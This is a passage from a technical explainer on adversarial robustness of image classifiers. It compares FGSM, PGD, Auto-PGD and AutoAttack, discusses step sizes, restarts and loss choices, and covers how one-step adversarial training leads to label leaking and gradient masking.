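| 4 | (0.4, 0) | 0.65 | −0.65 | (7, 2) |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.25 | (7, 2) |
| 9 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.35 | 1.05 | (7, 2) |

The first two steps follow FGSM's direction. After the second step, the other unit is on and the derivative for x₂ is positive, so the attack starts increasing x₂ instead of decreasing it. The network misclassifies the input at step 5. From then on, clipping holds x₁ at 0.5 while x₂ keeps rising, until step 9 reaches the corner with the highest margin in the box.

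On this network, the whole gain comes from recomputing the gradient, so the steps don't have to be small. With α = 0.5, the first step reaches the same point as FGSM, (0.5, −0.5). The gradient there is (7, 2), so the second step goes to (0.5, 0), where m = 0.05 and the network is wrong. The third step reaches (0.5, 0.5).

Small steps do help if the attacker wants a small perturbation. The perturbation at step 5 has an ℓ2 length of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for both FGSM's failed attempt and the final corner. An attack that stops at its first success can therefore return a shorter perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget. FGSM can't do this because ε largely fixes the length of its perturbation.

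On version B, many small steps do no better than one. The first step again goes to (0.1, −0.1), but in this network it lowers the second unit's input from −0.15 to −0.25. The unit stays off, the gradient stays at (1, −1), and the attack reaches (0.5, −0.5) at step 5 with m = −2. Each further step leaves the box, and projection returns the point to the corner, which is a local maximum of the margin within the box. The highest margin in the box is again 1.05, at (0.5, 0.5), but the attack would not get there from (0, 0) with more steps or a different step size.

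A random start can. The second unit is on wherever x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 0.15. There the gradient is (1, −1) + 3·(1, 2) = (4, 5), and the attack climbs to (0.5, 0.5). From any other start the unit stays off and the attack ends at the bad corner. For a given x₁, a uniformly random x₂ lies above (0.15 − x₁)/2 with probability 0.5 − (0.15 − x₁)/2, and averaging over x₁ gives

0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425

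An attacker who makes several random starts, known as restarts, keeps any adversarial example that one of them finds. One start fails 57.5% of the time, three all fail 19% of the time (0.575³), and ten all fail about 0.4% of the time.

Random starts look more effective in this example because it has only two inputs. In an image network, random changes to the pixels mostly cancel in each first-layer unit, as they did in the linear example, so a random start will mainly switch units that were already close to zero. ADV-ReLU deliberately selects such units, using their inputs and inherited gradients.

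### Fitting the step to the budget

An iterative attack's step size α, number of steps T and perturbation limit ε must be chosen together. A pixel can move at most αT in T steps. It needs to move ε to get from its original value to an edge of the allowed range, and 2ε to cross from one edge to the other, which a randomly started pixel may have to do. The ratio αT/ε therefore measures how much room the attack has to reverse a pixel's direction.

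Kurakin and colleagues left little room for steps in the wrong direction. At ε = 16, their 20 steps of 1 add up to only 1.25 times ε. A pixel whose first k steps go the wrong way can end at most 20 − 2k from its original value in the right direction. After three wrong steps, it can get no further than 14, short of the limit of 16.

Later evaluations usually give PGD more steps or restarts. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD takes, evaluates models with 20 steps of ε/4, a random start and three restarts. *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on a method of adversarial training, uses 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts at ε = 8/255.

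| Setting | ε | α | T | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, without clipping | any | ε/T | any | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5 |
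| *MemLoss* | 8/255 | 0.01 | 40 | 12.75 |
| Doldo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | 250 |

On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by up to 0.4. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so if the attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, each of these pixels has an interval only about 0.3 wide, and the steps can cross it from any random start. Without that limit, the interval would be about 0.6 wide, and 40 steps could not cross all of it.

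Larger steps let the attack move farther in the same number of steps, but less precisely. Suppose the loss peaks when a pixel has changed by 0.27 and the step is 0.1. The attack goes to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, passing the peak, and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. It can't settle because a sign step keeps its full size near the peak, whereas a step along the raw gradient would shrink.

Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD fails on a robust image, it often ends up cycling among a few points on the boundary of the box, where at least one pixel is at its limit. Each step of the usual fixed-step attack depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves, and more steps are useless. They added a check that stops the attack when a point recurs or when the network makes a mistake. On 12 defended models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image,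 the check left robust accuracy unchanged. It cut the number of steps by roughly 90% or more on eight of the models, by a little over 40% on two, and by less than 2% on the last two, where cycles were rare.

Their step counts also show that most successful attacks need few steps. The median was only two or three steps of ε/4 for each of the 12 models. A few images needed many more, and an evaluator can't know in advance which ones. On one defended ImageNet model, ConvNeXt-L, plain PGD took 29 million steps in total and the version with the check took 2.7 million, while FGSM would have taken one per image.

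Researchers disagree about whether a fixed step is a real weakness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) gives the fixed step and the cross-entropy loss as the two reasons why PGD can make a model look much more robust than it is. The paper proposes Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. Doldo and colleagues compared a fixed step of ε/4 with Auto-PGD on seven CIFAR models. The fixed step gave lower robust accuracy on five of them, by 7 to 12 points on four of those five. This is good evidence that a well-chosen fixed step can compete, but Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size.

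Random restarts made PGD only slightly stronger in two comparisons. In the same comparison as above, Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random point whenever it entered a cycle, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. *MemLoss* found only a small drop from adding steps or restarts on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports consistent gains from three random starts on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which match images with text, but the restarts didn't change which models were more vulnerable. Some gain is expected, because the best of several attempts can't be worse than the first.

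### How much the extra steps bring

On undefended networks, PGD lowers accuracy much more than FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8. FGSM reduced the smaller network's accuracy from 92.7% to 27.5%, and seven steps of PGD reduced it to 1.2%. Twenty steps reduced it only slightly further, to 0.8%. The wider network's accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM, 4.1% after seven steps of PGD and 3.5% after twenty. Adding a small random perturbation before a single FGSM step also strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy to 19.6% on the smaller network and 25.1% on the wider one.

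Kurakin and colleagues made the first large comparison on ImageNet, using the network Inception v3 and all 50,000 validation images, with ε from 2 to 128. Even at the smallest values of ε, FGSM halved the top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. Increasing ε further barely reduced accuracy until ε = 32. Beyond that, accuracy fell slowly towards zero, but by then FGSM was adding so much noise that people couldn't recognise the images either. The basic iterative method was a stronger attack than FGSM below ε = 48 and stopped improving above it. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at quite small values of ε.

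A follow-up on adversarial training, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, makes it possible to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the target. It has figures for the least-likely-class attack in one step and in many. These are the top-1 accuracies of an ordinarily trained Inception v3, which scored about 78% on clean images:

| ε | Least likely class, one step | Least likely class, iterated | Basic iterative method |
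|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 25.9% |

The two least-likely-class columns use the same loss and budget. Raising the budget above 4 does not help the one-step attack, which does slightly worse at 16, while the iterated attack keeps improving. One would expect this if the gradient at the original image gives a useful direction only near that image. A longer step in the same direction would then gain little, while computing a new gradient would let the attack use the larger budget.

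With the true label, iteration helped much less. On 1,000 images at ε = 16, FGSM caused a top-1 error rate of 65% and the basic iterative method 78%. The gap was wider for top-5 errors, at 46% for FGSM and 76% for the iterative method. A top-5 error means the right class is not among the network's five most probable ones. So the additional steps mostly pushed the right class further down the list on images that FGSM could already make the network misclassify. It isn't clear why the basic method still failed on about a quarter of the images. The method can do better, because Dong and colleagues report a 100% success rate for it, under the name I-FGSM, on Inception v3, compared with 72.3% for FGSM.

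Taking many small steps requires more computation than taking one. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), points out that a one-step attack may be the only practical choice for tasks that already need a lot of computation, such as reinforcement learning. The extra computation has not stopped people from using many-step attacks to evaluate image models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack that relies on gradients alone.

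### Printing and photographing the result

Iterative perturbations are more fragile than one-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues found this when they tested whether adversarial examples still work in the physical world. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photos automatically and fed them back to Inception v3. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light and deliberately did not control the angle or distance.

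Their main measure was the destruction rate. It counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, and gives the share of these that it classified correctly again in the photograph. For randomly chosen images at ε = 16, the results were:

| Attack | Top-1 accuracy, digital image | Top-1 accuracy, photograph | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
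| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, iterated | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The ranking reverses in the photographs, where the attack that almost always worked on the digital file did the least harm. It still lowered accuracy below the 71.1% that the network scored on photographs of the matching clean images. Each row is based on only 102 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the basic iterative method had a higher destruction rate than FGSM at all four budgets tested, from 2 to 16.

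The gap widened when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test using only adversarial images that the network had misclassified digitally with at least 80% confidence. FGSM's destruction rate fell to 5.1%, and the basic iterative method's rose to 60.0%. They suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. In the follow-up paper, they found that iterative examples also transferred to other networks less often than FGSM examples did.

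In a separate test on 1,000 images, changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. These operations alter neighbouring pixels in different ways, whereas a change in brightness shifts them together and leaves most of the fine pattern intact.

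## Does PGD find the worst perturbation that is allowed?

PGD increases the loss until no small step raises it further, but a higher maximum may exist elsewhere within the budget. On version B of the two-unit network, more than half of all random starts ended at the wrong corner. Mądry and colleagues argued that this rarely happens on real image networks, and that PGD gets close enough to the maximum that a network that resists it will also resist any other gradient-based attack. Results from later attacks supported this fairly well on the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained, but on many other networks the perturbations PGD found were far from the worst allowed.

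### Attack and defence as one formula

Write θ for the network's weights, S for the set of allowed perturbations and E for the average over the data. Mądry and colleagues define the goal of a robust classifier as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low at the worst allowed perturbation. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, no perturbation in S can change the prediction.

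That guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. A network can therefore have a low loss on the examples PGD finds and a high loss on others that it did not find.

Training also depends on the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem implies that a trainer can compute the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights by finding the worst perturbation and holding it fixed. The theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold here, because ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

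### 100,000 random starts

Their main evidence comes from running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ box around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

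The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the box contains many separate maxima with nearly equal loss.

Mądry and colleagues accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

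The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a loss is the sum of 3,072 independent terms, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, and the random start determines whether each term ends at 0 or 1, with equal chance. Runs then finish near 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 28. The best of 100,000 runs would reach roughly 1,660, but the true maximum is 3,072. The loss of a real network doesn't split into independent terms like this, but the example shows that many runs can finish at similar losses and all be far from the maximum.

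A loss curve that levels off is also poor evidence of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded PGD's path on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

### The original results

Mądry and colleagues then trained networks against PGD and attacked them in several ways. These are their white-box results from 2017:

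| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on a margin loss, 30 or 40 steps | 94.0% | 46.8% |

These numbers were remarkable at the time, since the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MNIST network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The table also gives the conjecture some support, because switching to a margin loss did not make the attack stronger on either dataset. Adversarial examples made on other networks lowered accuracy less than PGD on the network's own weights.

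But the MNIST column shows that one run of PGD is not enough. A single 40-step run fooled the network on 5.6% of the images (98.8 minus 93.2), while 100 steps with 20 restarts fooled it on 9.5%, so the short run missed about four in ten of the known failures. The losses can still be tightly clustered, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction when an image is already close to the decision boundary.

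### How PGD fails with correct gradients

PGD can fail even on a network with an ordinary backward pass. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein analysed the main causes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A later section covers defences that make gradients useless to an attacker.

One cause is the cross-entropy loss on a very confident network. Its input gradient is

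∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i·∇ₓz_i, summed over the wrong classes i

Small coefficients alone don't affect a sign step. The trouble comes from rounding. Take two classes and the usual 32-bit arithmetic:

1. At a lead of about 17 for the right logit, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1. The first term vanishes, while the second survives.
2. The sign can now be wrong. If raising a pixel lifts the right logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong one at a rate of 1, the attacker should lower that pixel. With the first term gone, the computed derivative is positive and the attack raises it.
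3. At a lead of about 104, the wrong class's probability rounds to 0 as well. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD stays where it is.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from a published defence. Nearly every entry of its computed input gradient was zero, so 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the same attack became much more effective. In their main tests, a cross-entropy attack left this network with 79.67% robust accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, although its true robust accuracy is at most 40.22%.

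Cross-entropy can also favour the wrong perturbation even without rounding. Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 2 for the right class and 0 for the others. One perturbation raises all nine wrong logits to 1.5, and another raises a single wrong logit to 2.2. The first gives a loss of 1.87 and the second 1.20, so maximising cross-entropy favours the first, although only the second causes a misclassification.

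The fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every size, the loss levelled off below what an adaptive step size achieved. Most of the increase came in the first few steps, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better final result. An evaluator therefore can't judge an attack's strength from its number of steps.

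PGD with too few steps can still greatly overestimate robustness. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked networks that lost their robustness partway through training. Robust accuracy was as high as 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, while ten-step PGD was breaking the same network. This may be partly because three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, and the budget was 8/255.

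### Better losses

The simplest fix is to maximise the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the right one, z_y), which Carlini and Wagner had already used in their attack. Its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. In the ten-class example, the two perturbations have margins of −0.5 and 0.2, so the margin ranks them correctly. But it still depends on the scale of the logits. A defender could multiply them all by a constant so small that the gradient rounds to zero, without changing the predictions.

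Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on for the logits from highest to lowest. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the DLR loss. If the first class is correct, the loss is −2/3 both for logits of 3, 1 and 0 and for logits of 300, 100 and 0, where cross-entropy would have no usable gradient. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong. Because of the denominator, the loss also rises as the second-highest logit moves further above the third, which directs the attack towards a single rival class.

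The version for a target class t has a different denominator:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss would always be −1 when the target was the third-highest class, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step with a rule, so that the user chooses only the total number of steps. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

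1. Start with a step size of 2ε. The first step takes every pixel with a non-zero derivative to one edge of its interval.
2. At each later step, compute the usual PGD point z from the current point x_t. Then move to Π(x_t + 0.75·(z − x_t) + 0.25·(x_t − x_{t−1})), which mixes in some of the previous move.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
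5. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores the box with long steps first, then searches more finely around the best point. With more steps in total, it explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly but usually ends higher.

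Croce and Hein tested the step rule and the loss separately on 43 models. The table gives the average robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, which did best most often of the six fixed-step versions.

| Loss | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

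Changing the loss lowered the average by more than four points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two, so the loss was the bigger problem. The margin and DLR losses gave similar averages, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models. Doldo and colleagues found the opposite on most of their seven CIFAR models, so the advantage of Auto-PGD's adaptive step size evidently depends on the model.

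### AutoAttack and the numbers it overturned

No single attack worked well on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

| Component | How it searches | Amount of search |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, no target | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
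| Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a target class | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's outputs | 5,000 queries |

Trying several targets helps because an untargeted attack can move the input toward one incorrect class when another would have worked. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts and 35.93% under the targeted version.

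AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 models from recently published defences. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine further tests of defences that add randomness, AutoAttack's figure was always lower than the reported one, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

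| Model | Clean | Reported robust | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| The defence with vanishing gradients, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
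| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 64.22% | 29.35% |

Three years of better attacks lowered the reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network by only 3 points, while several defences reported to be more robust proved much weaker. (The public network's clean accuracy differs slightly from the one in their 2017 table.) Their MNIST network lost 1.1 points. The strongest component against it was Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so the gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples that a random search could find.

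The conjecture is false as a general claim about PGD on cross-entropy. In the worst case, APGD-CE left a CIFAR-10 model with 89.48% robust accuracy, and targeted APGD-DLR, which also uses only gradients, reduced it to zero. Projected gradient steps on a suitable loss still usually come close to the best known result. Across the 49 models, targeted APGD-DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best component, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.

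Even the strongest known attacks may not find the worst allowed perturbation, but for a few networks a proof limits how much they can miss. A verifier can sometimes prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer for a given image, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports it beside accuracy under AutoAttack, which can never be lower. For one MNIST model in the AutoAttack tests, certified accuracy was 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Such networks are trained to make proofs easy, and the CIFAR-10 one classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The most robust networks have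 no comparable proof, so nobody knows how many adversarial examples the attacks miss on them.

### Does the attack need the sign?

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the sign of the gradient gives the best single step for a linear loss. This argument is weaker over many steps, because a pixel can reach its limit in a later step, and the sign discards information about which pixels matter most. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Rethinking PGD Attack* whether PGD would do better with the raw gradient.

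Simply removing the sign made the attack weaker. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 43.19% after seven steps of ordinary PGD and 44.54% after seven steps with the raw gradient. Ordinary PGD pushed 86.9% of the pixels to the edge of the budget, while the raw gradient pushed only 59.1% there and left many pixels close to their original values.

Yang and colleagues blame the clipping for part of this. When a strong push takes a pixel far past its limit, clipping erases the excess, and one weak push the other way then moves the pixel back inside. Their method, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped perturbation h and clips only a copy of it to compute the gradient:

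h_{t+1} = h_t + α·∇L(x + clip(h_t))

If the limit is 1 and a pixel is pushed by +3 and then −1, ordinary clipping leaves it at 0. In RGD, h goes to 3 and then 2, so the pixel stays at its limit until later steps bring h below 1. The attack clips h once more at the end, so the result is always within the limit.

RGD reached 42.88% on the same network. In a wider comparison of seven-step attacks, it beat sign-based PGD in 17 of 19 settings and tied in the other two. The gains were at most 1.15 points and shrank as the number of steps increased from 5 to 20. When Yang and colleagues used RGD for the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.33 points, and in one case not at all. RGD improved transfer more. At ε = 8/255, its examples made on one ImageNet network fooled another, DenseNet-121, 59.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for PGD.

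So the sign is not necessary but convenient. Raw gradients differ greatly in size from network to network, and Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to at least 30,000 to find a good one. For PGD they needed to try only seven values between 0.2ε and 2ε. Their theoretical argument that larger moves help is also limited, because it gives only an upper bound on the gain from a step. That bound rules out a large gain from a small move but doesn't guarantee any gain from a large one.

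### Measuring robustness in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test, and RobustBench uses it for its rankings. The top CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a large network, WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The model of Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

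The second-placed model is the leading network with an added operation called MeanSparse. It has a higher AutoAttack score than the leader, 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it lower because its accuracy fell to 73.10% under an adapted attack that replaces MeanSparse's derivative in the backward pass. On that evidence, adding MeanSparse did not make the network more robust and may have made it slightly less so. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks by plain AutoAttack accuracy, so it puts the MeanSparse model first.

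The leading models are well above average. In Bunzel's survey of 186 RobustBench models, average robust accuracy was 53.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 32.1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) at the same ε, and 46.7% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The survey's newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024.

The main practical complaint about AutoAttack is how much computation it needs. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating the two leading CIFAR-10 models takes about 115 and 177 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Some researchers therefore run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and takes 40 steps instead of 100, and its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's.

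Pan and colleagues proposed a replacement, the constraint relaxation (CR) attack, a targeted sign-gradient attack that maximises L(x, y) − L(x, t), which simplifies to the margin z_t − z_y. For the first 10 of every 30 steps, the attack may exceed the perturbation budget by the current step size, which helps it get around local maxima. It then returns to the original budget, and only a perturbation within that budget counts as a success.

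The CR attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, though the differences were mostly tiny. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000. The CR attack also needed far less computation, averaging 108 forward and 65 backward passes per image on that model, compared with 5,810 and 1,431 for AutoAttack. The relaxation itself probably explains little of this reduction, because the same attack without it still matched AutoAttack's 73.71% on that model.

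Much of AutoAttack's computation barely changes the result on models like these. On another strong CIFAR-10 network, Pan and colleagues found that targeted APGD-DLR alone reached 67.78% with 649 forward passes per image, while the full ensemble reached 67.73% with 5,344. The other components are included for networks with misleading gradients, and an evaluator can't be sure in advance which networks those are.

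On the same network, the CR attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and 10 of them survived every run. An image that survives repeated runs of one attack therefore isn't necessarily safe, even when the attack is an ensemble.

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, measures this shortfall more systematically. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that it scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result any tested attack found, under a fixed limit on forward and backward passes. The reference point is again the best known perturbation, so the scores can't reveal an error that all the attacks share.

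Plain PGD is now used mainly for routine checks. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which PGD is used to test the network after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and decide when to stop training, while APGD-CE and AutoAttack are used to assess the finished model. Pan likewise uses ten-step PGD to choose between saved versions of a network and reports final results under AutoAttack and the CR attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses ten-step PGD as a standard and stable measure of the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports FGSM, 20-step PGD and 100-step PGD beside AutoAttack.

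A weaker attack is sometimes more informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many image classifiers, most of them undefended. It uses a simpler test than AutoAttack, which pushed nearly all the undefended models below 10% accuracy and made them hard to tell apart. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) counts how many PGD steps, up to 100, an attack needs to succeed against models that take images, instead of recording only whether it succeeds.

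PGD also needs a formula for the nearest allowed point, whatever loss or step rule it uses. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) note that this restricts it to budgets in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They propose a general solver for constrained optimisation, which can handle other measures of how much an image has changed.

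## Why can a network resist FGSM and still fall to PGD?

On the two-unit network, FGSM missed adversarial examples that extra steps or a random start could find, because the gradient at the original image pointed the wrong way for x₂. Training a network on FGSM examples can cause this, because training adjusts the same weights that determine which examples FGSM generates.

### Training on one-step examples

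Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM examples equal weight in the training loss:

0.5·L(x, y) + 0.5·L(x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

On MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two networks trained instead on random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM.

Examples made on the original, undefended network gave the new network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly above the 17.9% from examples made with its own gradient. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has the weights should normally do better than one who doesn't.

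Kurakin and colleagues took the method to ImageNet. They replaced half of each training batch with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. They also drew ε at random for each image, because a fixed ε made the network robust only to that value. These are the top-1 accuracies of Inception v3, with the attacks at ε = 16 out of 255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
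|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Least likely class, one step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Least likely class, iterated | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network resisted the one-step attack almost completely and lost less than one point of accuracy on clean images, but it gained essentially no robustness to iterated attacks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class because training on ordinary FGSM examples made attacked images easier for the network to classify than clean ones. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 86% to 89% of FGSM images. They named this effect label leaking. A label has leaked if the network is right when the attack uses the true label and wrong when the attack doesn't.

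With two classes, an FGSM perturbation can reveal the correct label. The loss is log(1 + exp(m)) if one label is right and log(1 + exp(−m)) if the other is, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. For a given image, FGSM adds some pattern s in the first case and −s in the second. A network that can distinguish s from −s can classify the image without using its content.

The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label. It also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM on the true label, and suggest using the model's own most likely label instead. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to notice next to the errors that FGSM caused.

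Label leaking can't explain the ImageNet table, though, because that network trained on least-likely-class examples, which don't depend on the true label, and it still fell to iterated attacks.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to the training objective, which is the loss at the point that the one-step attack reaches. This objective doesn't distinguish a network that is robust across the whole budget from one whose gradient sends the attack to a harmless point, because both can have a low loss there.

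Two ReLU units are enough to build the harmless kind. Suppose the margin depends on the change δ to a single pixel, with a budget of 0.5:

m = δ − 0.2 − 3·[ReLU(δ + 0.01) − ReLU(δ − 0.01)]

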